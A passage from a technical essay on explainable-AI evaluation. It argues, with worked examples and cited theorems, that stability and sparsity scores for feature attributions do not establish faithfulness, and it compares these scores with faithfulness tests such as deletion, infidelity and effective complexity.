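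Many stability scores compare only inputs with the same predicted class. This excludes the most obvious cases where the correct attribution changes, but correct attributions can also differ a lot between two almost identical inputs with the same output. Suppose a lender's model rejects anyone who has missed a payment or whose debts exceed 40% of their income, giving an output of 1 for rejection and 0 for approval. It rejects two applicants who have both missed a payment and whose debt ratios are 39.9% and 40.1%. The first would be approved without the missed payment, but the second would still be rejected because of the debt ratio. Relative to a reference applicant with no missed payment and low debt, the Shapley values for the first applicant are therefore 1 for the missed payment and 0 for the debt ratio, while for the second they are 0.5 each.

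Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network to classify points arranged in circles, then moved some test points slightly. The network put all the moved points in the same class as the originals, but for some of them its hidden-layer activations were far from those for the original point and resembled those for the other class. They conclude that an explanation should change where the model's behaviour does, so they divide the change in the explanation by the change in activations.

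Kiourti and colleagues instead tighten the definition of similar inputs by requiring the model's raw scores for the predicted class to be close as well. They argue that older stability scores partly measure the quality of the model. For example, Integrated Gradients had the worst sensitivity of the explainers they tested on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 83.9% accuracy, but ranked fourth for stability on a badly trained one with 56.9% accuracy. Their own score ranked the explainers in the same order on both classifiers, so it is more consistent, but an explainer that gives the same explanation for every input would still get a perfect result. Their definition also counts the two loan applicants as similar, since the output is 1 for both.

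### What the attacks on explanations show

The best-known evidence of instability comes from deliberate attacks. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (*Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, 2019) and Dombrowski and colleagues (*Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, 2019) search for tiny changes to an image that greatly alter its attribution but not its predicted class. Kamath and colleagues applied the first of these attacks to photographs of flowers, changing no colour value by more than 8 levels out of 255. In the examples they show, the overlap between the top pixels of the Integrated Gradients maps before and after the attack was between 0.04 and 0.45. According to Sarpong and Commey, adversarial manipulation can produce arbitrary attribution maps while barely changing the prediction.

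When the plain gradient changes but the prediction stays the same, the explainer can't be the only cause. The gradient is the exact slope of the model's output, so if it differs between two images, the model responds differently to small changes in them. An attribution that is faithful to the slope has to change as well. Kamath and colleagues cite a theorem that bounds the change in the gradient by roughly the distance between the inputs times the largest curvature of the model.

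So the attacks show that models can change sharply between close inputs, at least in their slopes. They don't settle whether the altered attributions are unfaithful, because that depends on what we take an attribution to mean. For example, Yeh and colleagues give a toy function whose output stays close to the average of its two features, a and b. In some narrow bands of inputs only a affects the output, and in the bands between them only b does. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), while at (20, 12.1) the output is 16.1 and the gradient is (0, 1).

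If an attribution is a claim about the effect of tiny changes, both gradients are exactly right, and their instability is a property of the model. But both give the wrong prediction for raising b by 4. The gradient at (20, 11.9) predicts no change in the output, and the gradient at (20, 12.1) predicts a rise of 4. The output actually rises by 2 from either point, so both predictions are off by 2, which gives an infidelity of 4 at each point.

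### When instability does prove unfaithfulness

In the zigzag example, we could have known that at least one prediction was wrong without measuring the effect of raising b. The two starting points are 0.2 apart, and within that distance the output changes by at most 0.2. The same is true of the two points we reach after raising b by 4. The true effects at the two starting points can therefore differ by at most 0.4, but the predicted effects differ by 4. At least one prediction must be off by at least (4 − 0.4)/2 = 1.8, so the infidelity is at least 1.8² = 3.24 at one of the two starting points.

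Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this in an appendix. In slightly simplified notation, with I again standing for the perturbation subtracted from the input,

highest infidelity within r of x ≥ ((A − B − B′) / 2)²,

where

- A is the most that the predicted effect φ·I changes when the input moves by up to r, averaged over the perturbations.
- B is the most that the model's output changes when the input moves by up to r.
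- B′ is the same quantity as B, measured around the perturbed inputs x − I and averaged over them.

The bound applies only when A is larger than B + B′. So if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, both at the input and at the altered inputs, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. This is the part of the argument from instability that holds. It does not require assuming that the model processes similar inputs similarly, because B and B′ measure whether it does.

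The theorem gives max-sensitivity only limited support, because A is a different quantity. Yeh and colleagues show that A is at most the average length of the perturbations times the max-sensitivity. This is only an upper limit, and an attribution can have high max-sensitivity while A is zero. The two gradients in the zigzag example are 1.41 apart, but if the perturbation raises a and b by 4 together, both correctly predict a rise of 4, so the explanation is unstable even though its infidelity for this perturbation is zero.

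The bound is also poorly suited to flagging individual explanations, because it limits only the worst infidelity within r of the input. The explanation a user is looking at might be faithful while one for a neighbouring input is unfaithful.

Finally, B′ depends on the model's outputs at altered inputs. The loan example shows why it must. The model gives both applicants the same output, so looking only at the original inputs would suggest that their attributions should match. Once we delete the missed payment, the outputs become 0 and 1, so B′ is large and the theorem correctly doesn't imply that an explainer is unfaithful for giving the applicants different attributions. But measuring B and B′ requires querying the model on inputs near x and on altered versions of them, and those are the same outputs needed to calculate infidelity directly. The theorem explains how instability and infidelity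 are related, but using it doesn't remove the need for a faithfulness test.

### Why a stable attribution can be wrong

The converse does not hold in general, so a good stability score does not show that an explanation is faithful. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation, which ignores the input, has the best possible sensitivity. C and D are examples, and both have a max-sensitivity of 0.

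One might reply that nobody uses constant explainers and that they are easy to screen out, for instance by requiring the attribution to vary at least a little. But explainer B passes any such check, and the same trick works on every explainer. Take any explainer φ and any fixed reordering P of the feature labels, such as swapping the scores for income and age every time. The reordered attributions satisfy

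‖Pφ(y) − Pφ(x)‖ = ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖,

because moving the entries of a vector around doesn't change its length. The max-sensitivity is therefore exactly the same, whatever the model, the input or the radius. So are the local Lipschitz estimate and the average sensitivity. The three relative stability scores don't change either, since each percentage change in a score moves along with its label. Top-k overlap also stays the same, because the two sets of top features get the same new labels.

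The reordering makes the explanation unfaithful, as B's poor results on the faithfulness tests showed. The linear model's four features can be ordered in 24 ways, so A is one of 24 explainers with identical stability at every input, and the other 23 assign wrong scores. No formula based on these stability scores could distinguish A from the others. The location-sensitive overlap of Kamath and colleagues does use the positions of pixels, so randomly scrambling an image's attribution map would usually change it. But flipping every map from left to right would not change it, because neighbouring pixels stay neighbours.

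This kind of error can arise in practice when a program reorders the columns of a table before passing it to a model but doesn't reorder the feature names to match. Every attribution then has its scores attached to the wrong names, but the explainer's stability scores don't change.

There is one useful exception. Suppose we know that the attribution is the model's true gradient. When we subtract a perturbation I from the input, the change in output is equal to the average slope along the way multiplied by I. If the slope at every point within a distance r of x differs from the slope at x by no more than s, then the gradient's prediction can be off by at most r × s for any perturbation no longer than r. This gives

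infidelity of the gradient ≤ r² × (max-sensitivity at radius r)².

The inequality follows from a step in one of Yeh and colleagues' proofs, in which they bound both the infidelity and the sensitivity of the gradient by the model's curvature. The guarantee holds because the gradient has a known connection to the model. The reordered gradient has the same max-sensitivity, but the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

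The guarantee is hard to use in practice. The radius has to be at least as large as the perturbations, but deleting a feature usually moves the input much further than the small distances at which people measure stability. The bound quickly becomes loose over larger distances. In the zigzag example, for a perturbation of length 4, it guarantees only that the infidelity is at most 16 × 2 = 32, but the actual infidelity is 4. The bound also requires the true maximum, which a sample of 50 random neighbours can easily miss. SHAP and LIME don't report the gradient, so the inequality doesn't apply to them.

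### Other properties called stability or robustness

Much of the apparent support for stability as a proxy comes from work on other properties with the same name. They differ in what the researcher varies, and some of them do compare the explanation with the model's behaviour:

| What varies | What a good result looks like | Does the score check the explanation against the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | The attribution barely changes | No |
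| The features marked as important | A small change to them flips the prediction | Yes |
| The number of features in the explanation | Adding a few more rarely changes the prediction | Yes |
| The explainer's random seed | The attribution or ranking barely changes | No |
| The model, through retraining | The ranking stays the same | No |

In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) look for the smallest change to the features that an explanation marks as important that makes the model misclassify the input. Kiourti and colleagues say a lower score is better, because the model should be easy to fool through the features it relies on. This is a faithfulness test similar to a deletion test, but it searches for the most effective small change instead of inserting a fixed replacement value. In their work on language models, Yin and colleagues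 (2021) also use a test that perturbs the features marked as important.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines stability for attributions that select a set of features. A selection is stable if adding up to r more features never changes the model's prediction, and a softer version allows occasional changes. In one example, LIME and SHAP select largely overlapping sets of features, but their stability rates are quite different when r is 2. Similar explanations can therefore get different results on this test, which is only possible because the test uses the model's predictions.

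### Random variation between runs

SHAP and LIME often rely on random sampling, so they can give different attributions for the same model and input. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how much of an explainer's feature ranking is stable across runs. They run the explainer 50 times on an input, estimate the distribution of each feature's score, and find the largest k for which the top k features have clearly separate distributions. SHAP was generally more stable than LIME on four tabular datasets, and on two of them SHAP's scores were practically identical from run to run.

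Instability is much stronger evidence of error when the explanation method is rerun on the same model and input. If a feature has a single correct score, two runs that give different scores can't both be right. The average squared error over many runs equals the variance plus the square of the bias, so it is at least as large as the variance. If a feature's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, its typical error (the root mean square) is at least 0.2.

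Low variation still gives no information about the bias. Conti and colleagues prove that if an explainer's scores converge on the true importances, and these are all different, the separation between features approaches its maximum. But the proof would also work for scores that converge on distinct wrong values. Explainer B ranks the features backwards, yet it would get the best possible result because it uses no random sampling.

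### Stability across retrained models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. By "stable" they mean that the ranking stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed, and their rankings concern a feature's overall importance in a model, not its contribution to a single output. Their proof therefore does not show that faithfulness conflicts with stability under small input changes.

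If two features are so closely related that a model can rely mainly on either one and be about equally accurate, no method of ranking features can be faithful, stable and complete. Training can produce one model that relies more on the first feature and another that relies more on the second. A faithful method must rank the features in opposite orders for the two models, but a stable method must rank them in the same order. A complete method must put one above the other, so it can't rank them as tied.

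Caraker and colleagues find that the importance ranking of two interchangeable features flips in up to half of retrained models, and they report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their example, a credit model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are typically strongly correlated in lending data. Over 20 retrainings, SHAP could rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. In their idealised account of gradient boosting (a method that builds a model from many small decision trees), the feature picked first ends up with 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.9, it has about 5.3 times the importance.

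Caraker and colleagues average the attributions of many retrained models, which they say reduces the rate of flips to below 1% with 25 models or more. But averaging gives interchangeable features equal attributions. Suppose one model computes 4a and another computes 4e, where e is an exact copy of a. When both features are 1, the faithful attributions for a and e are (4, 0) for the first model and (0, 4) for the second. Their average, (2, 2), is stable but describes neither model. Caraker and colleagues don't count a tie as unfaithful, because it doesn't contradict either model's ranking of the features. That is reasonable if the question is which features carry useful information. But if a lender has deployed the model that computes 4a, a notice that gives equal weight to e is wrong.

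The theorem is therefore not an objection to max-sensitivity, which keeps the model fixed. In this example, each model's gradient is the same at every input, so its max-sensitivity is 0 even though the ranking reverses between models. The theorem does show that instability across retraining is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because faithful attributions have to change when retraining changes which features a model depends on.

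### The case that robust interpretations are faithful

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives the clearest recent statement in favour of a link between stability and faithfulness. It is a position paper that cites Yin and colleagues as evidence and has no experiment of its own on this point. It also warns that results can vary significantly with the criterion used to measure faithfulness.

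Its notion of robustness is much broader than max-sensitivity. A robust interpretation has to identify the same mechanism across runs and hold both under perturbations and on inputs unlike the training data. The main example is a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and that one neuron determines whether the model uses the masculine article. The neuron could be detecting doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or detecting men. Both interpretations fit every training example. To tell them apart, a researcher has to try a sentence about a male nurse or a female doctor and check the neuron's response.

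This is a good argument for testing interpretations on new inputs. An interpretation that keeps making correct predictions about the model in unfamiliar conditions is more likely to be faithful, for the same reason that a scientific theory gains support from passing new tests. But that support comes from comparing the interpretation's predictions with the neuron's behaviour. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* concedes that both readings of the neuron are reproducible and that only their different predictions on unfamiliar inputs can decide between them. Max-sensitivity involves no such comparison, so an explainer that always gave the word "doctor" all the credit would have a max-sensitivity of 0 whether the neuron was detecting doctors or men.

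## Sparsity and complexity of an attribution

Sparsity, or its opposite, complexity, is easier to measure than stability, because we can calculate it from a single attribution. The two most common scores both start by turning the attribution into shares, ignoring signs:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / (|φ₁| + … + |φ_d|),

where φᵢ is the score of feature i and d is the number of features.

Bhatt and colleagues define complexity as the entropy of these shares:

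entropy complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The entropy is 0 if one feature has all the mass and ln d if all d features have equal shares, so a lower value means a simpler attribution. The maximum therefore differs between datasets, as *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* points out, and a raw value means little without the number of features. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, normalises the entropy so that inputs with different numbers of features are comparable.

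The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, runs the other way, so higher means sparser. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, sort the shares from the smallest, p₍₁₎, to the largest, p₍d₎, and calculate

Gini index = 1 − 2 Σ p₍ₖ₎ (d − k + 0.5) / d.

The Gini index of an attribution is 0 when all d features have equal shares and 1 − 1/d when a single feature has all the mass. This maximum is nearly 1 for an image but only 0.75 for four features. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) checked the common measures against six properties that a measure of sparsity should have, such as that moving mass from a large value to a small one lowers the sparsity. Only the Gini index had all six. These properties apply to any list of numbers, so they support using the Gini index to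 measure sparsity but don't connect sparsity to faithfulness.

Here are both scores for the four explainers of the linear model 4a + 3b + 2c + d at (1, 1, 1, 1):

| Explainer | Attribution | Entropy (lower is simpler) | Gini index (higher is sparser) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (faithful) | (4, 3, 2, 1) | 1.28 | 0.25 |
| B (labels reversed) | (1, 2, 3, 4) | 1.28 | 0.25 |
| C (all on d) | (0, 0, 0, 10) | 0 | 0.75 |
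| D (equal scores) | (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 1.39 | 0 |

C gets the best possible result on both scores, although it names only the least important feature, and A only ties with B.

The two scores give the same order here, but they can disagree. The attribution (12, 1, 1, 1) is sparser than (7.5, 7.5, 0, 0) by the Gini index, at 0.55 to 0.50, but more complex by entropy, at 0.72 to 0.69. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a similar disagreement on images. One explainer's maps had a few very large spikes on a noisy background, which gave them a high Gini index. The other explainer's maps had no such spikes but less background noise, and their entropy was lower.

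### Only the sorted magnitudes count

An attribution like C can win in other cases too, because both formulas use only the sizes of the scores. As with stability, swapping the scores between features doesn't change the result, and neither does changing their signs. An applicant might read in a rejection notice that their high income counted against them when it actually counted in their favour, and the attribution behind the notice can have exactly the same entropy as the correct one.

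A's four scores can go in 24 orders, and each score can be positive or negative, so there are 24 × 16 = 384 attributions with A's entropy and Gini index. Only one of them is faithful. Replacing the linear model with any other model would not change the entropy or Gini index of any of the 384.

The deletion test has the complementary limitation that it ignores the sizes of the scores. In *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026), three methods ranked the features of a price model in the same order, so they all got the same deletion score, 0.980, compared with 0.666 for deleting features at random (higher is better in this version of the test). Their Gini indices still ranged from 0.531 to 0.616, and this variation gave no information about the deletion result.

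In the same paper's model of retail orders, the rankings by sparsity and by deletion score did differ. The sparsest method, with a Gini index of 0.587, also had the best deletion score, 0.412. Of the other two, Shapley values for explained variance were much sparser than TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees (0.581 against 0.257), but had a slightly worse deletion score (0.380 against 0.390). Three methods on one model are too few to estimate how often the sparsest method also has the best deletion score.

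### The two versions of effective complexity

One complexity score does consult the model, at least in its original form. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, proposed effective complexity, which is the number of top-ranked features we have to hold fixed to keep the output roughly the same while the others vary:

effective complexity = the smallest k for which E[ℓ(f(x), f(x̃ₖ))] < ε.

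Here x̃ₖ is x with all but its k highest-ranked features drawn at random, ℓ measures the change in the output, and ε is the tolerance.

For the linear model, suppose the features we don't hold fixed are 0 or 1 with equal chance, ℓ is the absolute change in the output, and the tolerance is 1.75. Under A, we fix a and b first. Varying c and d then changes the output by 1.5 on average, so A's effective complexity is 2. Under B, we fix d, c and b before a. Varying a alone still changes the output by 2 on average, so B's effective complexity is 4. C's effective complexity is 3 or 4, depending on how we break the tie between a, b and c.

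Despite its name, this measure is a faithfulness test, closely related to sufficiency. A low value means that the attribution's few top-ranked features were enough to hold the output nearly constant. A high value is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that the ranking is poor or that the model needs many features. As in the deletion test, the score depends only on the ranking.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested effective complexity on a news excerpt that a neural network had classified by topic. The plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients each gave non-zero scores to 25 words, so a simple count could not separate them, but their effective complexities were 17, 13 and 6. For each method, the researchers then kept only that many of the top-scoring words and replaced the others with random words. The network still chose the original topic for 77%, 75% and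 76% of the altered texts, so the words selected by Integrated Gradients preserved the topic about as often with a much smaller set. However, its scores matched the importance of individual words less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.35 for gradient times input.

The name now also refers to a much simpler measure. In the Quantus toolkit, "effective complexity" is the number of scores whose absolute value exceeds a threshold, computed without querying the model. With a threshold of 0.5, the counts for A, B, C and D are 4, 4, 1 and 4, so C again has the lowest complexity. Counting features above a threshold is a common way to measure the size of an explanation, according to a catalogue of metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also used a count of non-zero scores, but they called it complexity and kept it separate from effective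 complexity. *DocXEval* also treats the two as separate measures.

Results are hard to interpret because the two versions share a name. *VARSHAP* (2025), which proposes a variance-based attribution method, reports effective complexity with an epsilon of 0.05. Epsilon would be a tolerance for changes in the output in the original version, but in the toolkit's version it is the threshold that a score has to exceed. A good result would be evidence about the model under the original version, but would only describe the attribution under the toolkit's.

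### Which arguments for sparsity concern faithfulness

The usual argument for sparsity is that a short explanation is easier to take in. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds that the features that remain should also have clearly different scores, since a list of equally weighted features doesn't help the reader decide what to look at first.

Some researchers explicitly use sparsity only as a measure of readability. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for groups of interacting pixels in image classifiers, uses the Gini index to measure how comprehensible an explanation is and tests faithfulness separately. *FRInGe* (2026), a variant of Integrated Gradients, reports the Gini index as a descriptive statistic and leaves it out of the faithfulness evaluation. Subhash and colleagues call entropy computationally convenient but note that it may not match how people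 think of complexity, so it may not be a reliable measure even of readability.

Chalasani and colleagues also want explanations to be human-friendly, but their description of sparseness adds that irrelevant or weakly relevant features should get negligible scores. This is partly a faithfulness requirement, since relevance depends on the model. The Gini index can't check it, because the formula doesn't take into account which features are relevant. For example, C scores the three most relevant features as zero and still gets the highest possible Gini index.

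Another argument, which does concern faithfulness, is that errors in an attribution tend to spread mass over features that don't matter. This is plausible when the correct attribution is sparse. Suppose the correct attribution is (10, 0, 0, 0) and a noisy explainer returns (9, 1, −1, 1). The entropy rises from 0 to 0.84, so the score correctly penalises the noise.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez found something similar with a known function of six variables, two of which have no effect. Three real explainers gave non-zero scores only to the four active variables, while random attributions gave them to all six. The number of non-zero scores therefore distinguished the random attributions from the real explainers, but it didn't distinguish the real explainers from one another, even though the rank correlation between their scores and the variables' actual importance ranged from 0.59 to 0.99.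 Effective complexity did slightly better, at 3 for the two explainers with the higher correlations, 4 for Integrated Gradients and 6 for the random attributions.

The remaining argument is that many models rely on only a few features, so a faithful attribution should be sparse. Here we can say exactly what follows. Suppose we know that the correct attribution has at most k non-zero scores. An explainer that spreads its mass over more features must be wrong about some of them, and

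total absolute error ≥ the sum of the d − k smallest values of |φᵢ|.

For example, if a model uses only one of its four features, D's attribution is off by at least 7.5 in total, whichever feature the model uses. So if we know that the model is sparse, we can use an attribution's complexity to prove that it is unfaithful. Even then, we can't use sparsity to prove that an attribution is faithful, because if the model were 10a, the bound for C would be 0 although C's actual error would be 20.

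The bound requires a value for k, which depends on the model. This value may be known if someone built the model to use few features, but otherwise finding it means examining or querying the model. Assuming a small k because the task seems simple is risky. Chalasani and colleagues point out that ordinary training can leave a model with significant weights on many weak features, and they use adversarial training to shrink those weights. A faithful attribution for a model with many such weights has to include the weak features, even if they make it harder to read.

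The choice of reference also affects how sparse a faithful attribution is. If we explain the linear model at (1, 1, 1, 1) relative to (0, 1, 1, 1) instead of all zeros, only a differs from the reference, so the correct attribution is (4, 0, 0, 0). The entropy falls from 1.28 to 0 without any change to the model. Sparse inputs can also make attributions sparse. Chalasani and colleagues note that most of the area in pictures of handwritten digits is black, so even an ordinary model's attributions can have a high Gini index. They therefore compare changes in the index between models trained on the same data and give little weight to its level.

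### A model that uses every feature equally

Now suppose the model is

g(a, b, c, d) = 2.5a + 2.5b + 2.5c + 2.5d.

At (1, 1, 1, 1), with an all-zeros baseline, the correct attribution is (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), so D is now the only faithful one of the four vectors in the table. The complexity scores depend only on the vectors, which are unchanged, so D still ranks last on both entropy and the Gini index, and C still ranks first.

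Noise also has the opposite effect on this model. If an explainer's errors turn the correct attribution into (4, 3, 2, 1), the entropy falls from 1.39 to 1.28 and the Gini index rises from 0 to 0.25. The errors make the explanation worse but improve both scores. Any error that makes the shares unequal will do the same, since equal shares have the worst possible value on each score.

The problem gets worse with more features. If a model averages 100 features that all equal 1, the faithful attribution has an entropy of 4.61 and a Gini index of 0. An explainer that attributes the whole output to one feature has an entropy of 0 and a Gini index of 0.99, but setting that feature to zero lowers the output by only 1%.

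Original effective complexity handles the four-feature case better, though it doesn't identify D. With the same tolerance as before, every ranking gets a value of 3, because varying one feature changes the output by 1.25 on average and varying two changes it by 2.5. That is the right result for a ranking-based test, since no feature matters more than another. The value also correctly indicates that one or two features are not enough to explain the output, whereas C's attribution would lead a reader to believe they are.

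Models may depend on many features for good reasons. For example, a satellite image of a forest might have the same texture throughout, and a classifier could use all of it. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations of such classifiers, warns that complexity scores can underestimate the quality of an explanation and that the Gini index tends to penalise uniform attributions. A reader may still prefer a shorter explanation, but for such a model it would have to omit most of what the output depends on.

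### Why pixel scores misjudge images

Sparsity and complexity scores can be poor measures even of readability for images. An image explainer usually assigns a value to each pixel, and a score that doesn't depend on which feature received which value can't reflect where the pixels are.

In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a map that evenly highlights one square of 20 by 20 has an entropy of ln 400, or 5.99, and a Gini index of 0.96. Scattering the same 400 highlighted pixels across the image changes neither value, although the map then looks like static. Highlighting only ten isolated pixels lowers the entropy to 2.30 and raises the Gini index to 0.999. By both measures, the ten pixels are much simpler than the square, but a person would probably see the square as one thing and the pixels as ten.

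Entropy also depends on the image's resolution. If we double the width and height, the square covers 1,600 pixels and its entropy rises to 7.38, even though the picture looks the same. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of pixels doesn't fully fix this, since the normalised value rises from 0.65 to 0.70. The Gini index stays at 0.96 because the highlighted share of the image hasn't changed.

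Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, a benchmark of 17 explainers. Their three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly with each other, but rated Grad-CAM and similar methods, which highlight broad regions, as relatively complex. To the researchers, the maps from these methods looked more localised and less noisy than the others. They point out that all three metrics treat each pixel independently, and suggest that this may work for the small images on which the metrics were first demonstrated but not for larger ones. Because all three ignore how the pixels are arranged, their close agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Klein and colleagues recommend developing new metrics or going back to user studies.

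Differences in how implementations handle colour channels add to the confusion. According to its documentation, Xplique, another explanation toolkit, averages an image's colour channels before computing the entropy, while *FRInGe* treats every channel of every pixel as a separate entry in the Gini index. If a pixel's red channel has a score of 1 and its green channel a score of −1, averaging the signed scores would cancel them, but taking absolute values first would count both.

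One remedy is to score larger units. *DocXEval* adds up the attribution within groups of features before measuring complexity, and the same approach would count an image region as one item. The entropy then depends on the choice of groups. In the example, it is 0 if one group covers the whole square and 1.39 if the square is split equally among four groups.

Another measure is how well the map compresses as an image file, which *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports alongside entropy. A solid square usually compresses better than the same number of scattered pixels, so compressibility is probably closer to what a viewer would call simple. But it still involves no comparison with the model, so a square in an empty corner of the picture compresses about as well as one over the pixels the model uses.

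## What happens to faithfulness when an explanation is made more stable or sparser

If stability or sparsity tracked faithfulness, changing an attribution to improve either one should usually make it more faithful too. This can't hold for every change, since replacing explainer A with the constant vector C gives perfect stability and sparsity scores but a badly wrong attribution. Researchers have also tried milder changes: averaging attributions over nearby inputs, optimising several properties at once, combining explainers and retraining the model. Some of these improve faithfulness.

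### Averaging attributions over nearby inputs

We can smooth any explainer's attributions in the way SmoothGrad smooths gradients, by averaging them over nearby inputs. Yeh and colleagues prove two theorems about this. The first is

max-sensitivity of the smoothed attribution at x ≤ average max-sensitivity of the original attribution at the neighbours of x.

When x moves, all its neighbours move with it, so the average attribution changes by the average of the changes in their attributions. Some of these changes may cancel, and their average can't exceed the average of the largest possible changes.

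The theorem doesn't guarantee that the smoothed attribution is more stable than the original at x. For example, a model with one feature and output eˣ also has slope eˣ. Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise with standard deviation δ multiplies it by e^(δ²/2), because neighbours above x have much steeper slopes than those below and contribute more to the average. With δ = 1, every score and every change in the scores becomes 1.65 times as large.

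The second theorem concerns infidelity:

infidelity of the smoothed attribution at x ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original attribution at the neighbours.

Suppose we use each neighbour's attribution to predict the effect of a perturbation at x, and record the mean squared error. C₁ and C₂ are both fractions of this error, taken at the worst input:

- C₁ is the mean squared difference between the perturbation's true effect at x and its true effect at the neighbours. It is small when the model responds to the perturbation in much the same way throughout the neighbourhood.
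- C₂ is the part of the error that remains after we average the neighbours' predictions. It is small when some predictions are too high and others too low.

With C₁ = 0.04 and C₂ = 0.3, for example, the smoothed attribution has at most half the average infidelity of its neighbours. Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for C₁ ≤ 1/√2, but the bound makes sense only when C₁ is below 1/4, because otherwise 1 − 2√C₁ is not positive. Replacing one step of the proof with the triangle inequality gives a factor of C₂ / (1 − √C₁)², which works for any C₁ below 1.

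The zigzag function from the discussion of stability is a best case for the theorem. When b rises by 4, the plain gradient predicts that the output will rise by either 0 or 4, but it actually rises by 2. Averaged over several bands, the gradient is (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts a rise of 2. Here C₁ is 0 because the true effect is the same everywhere nearby, and C₂ is 0 because the errors cancel completely.

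Stabilising an explanation can therefore make it more faithful. But C₁ and C₂ both depend on the perturbation's true effects, so checking the condition requires the same kind of model queries as measuring infidelity, as does checking the earlier lower bound.

### How much smoothing helped in practice

Yeh and colleagues tested smoothing on 50 images from each of three datasets. They averaged each attribution over 200 noisy copies of the image and measured infidelity by removing random squares. These are some of the results before and after smoothing, where lower is better for both scores:

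| Dataset and explainer | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.88 → 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet, Guided Backprop | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

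Smoothing never made infidelity or max-sensitivity worse, but the improvement in one was a poor predictor of the improvement in the other. On CIFAR-10, the gradient's infidelity fell by 13% with no measurable gain in stability. On ImageNet, Guided Backprop's max-sensitivity fell by 62% and its infidelity stayed the same to two decimal places.

Yeh and colleagues also tested the reverse, computing the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity for this perturbation and measuring its stability. On MNIST, it was level with or slightly more stable than the smoothed attributions, and more stable than the rest. On ImageNet, its infidelity was only 0.04, but its max-sensitivity was 1.33, the worst of any explainer they tested there.

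The effect of smoothing on faithfulness also depends on the amount. As the smoothing radius on MNIST increased from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then rose. Someone who chose the radius by stability alone would pick the largest one, so a faithfulness test is needed to find the point where more smoothing starts to reduce faithfulness.

### Why another proof finds a cost

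Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that a model's robustness determines how stable its explanations are, so a robust model's explanations are already stable. (This can't hold for every conceivable explainer, since C is perfectly stable on any model.) They also prove that smoothing makes the explanations of a non-robust model strictly more stable. But they argue that smoothing can also make explanations less faithful, whatever the model, and they prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad. They report supporting experiments on six explainers and four network architectures.

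The two results are compatible because they use different measures of faithfulness. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, point out that under common settings Tan and Tian's measure is equivalent to gradient matching, the squared distance between the attribution and the model's gradient. The plain gradient has a distance of zero by definition, so any smoothing that changes it makes the score worse. Yeh and colleagues instead measure how well the attribution predicts the effect of a substantial perturbation, which the plain gradient often does badly.

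In the zigzag example, the point (20, 11.5) is in the middle of a band where only a affects the output, so raising b by 0.1 there doesn't change the output. The plain gradient, (1, 0), correctly predicts this, but the smoothed gradient predicts a rise of 0.05. If b rises by 4 instead, only the smoothed gradient is correct. The condition in Yeh and colleagues' theorem reflects this difference between small and large perturbations. For tiny perturbations, each neighbour's gradient gives the true effect at that neighbour, so C₁ is close to 1 and the guarantee no longer applies.

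Under gradient matching, smoothing can even fail to buy any stability. Here is what Gaussian smoothing with standard deviation δ does to the slope of three simple functions:

| Function | Slope | Smoothed slope | Stability | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 3x² | 3x² + 3δ² | Unchanged | Worse |
| eˣ | eˣ | e^(δ²/2) eˣ | Worse | Worse |
| sin x | cos x | e^(−δ²/2) cos x | Better | Worse |

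For x³, smoothing adds the same amount to the slope everywhere, so the differences in slope between inputs don't change. For sin x, it shrinks every slope towards zero, so stability improves because the scores get smaller. Tadesse and colleagues found in experiments that SmoothGrad's stability on a cubic function didn't depend on δ, and that on an exponential function, changing δ could make both stability and faithfulness worse.

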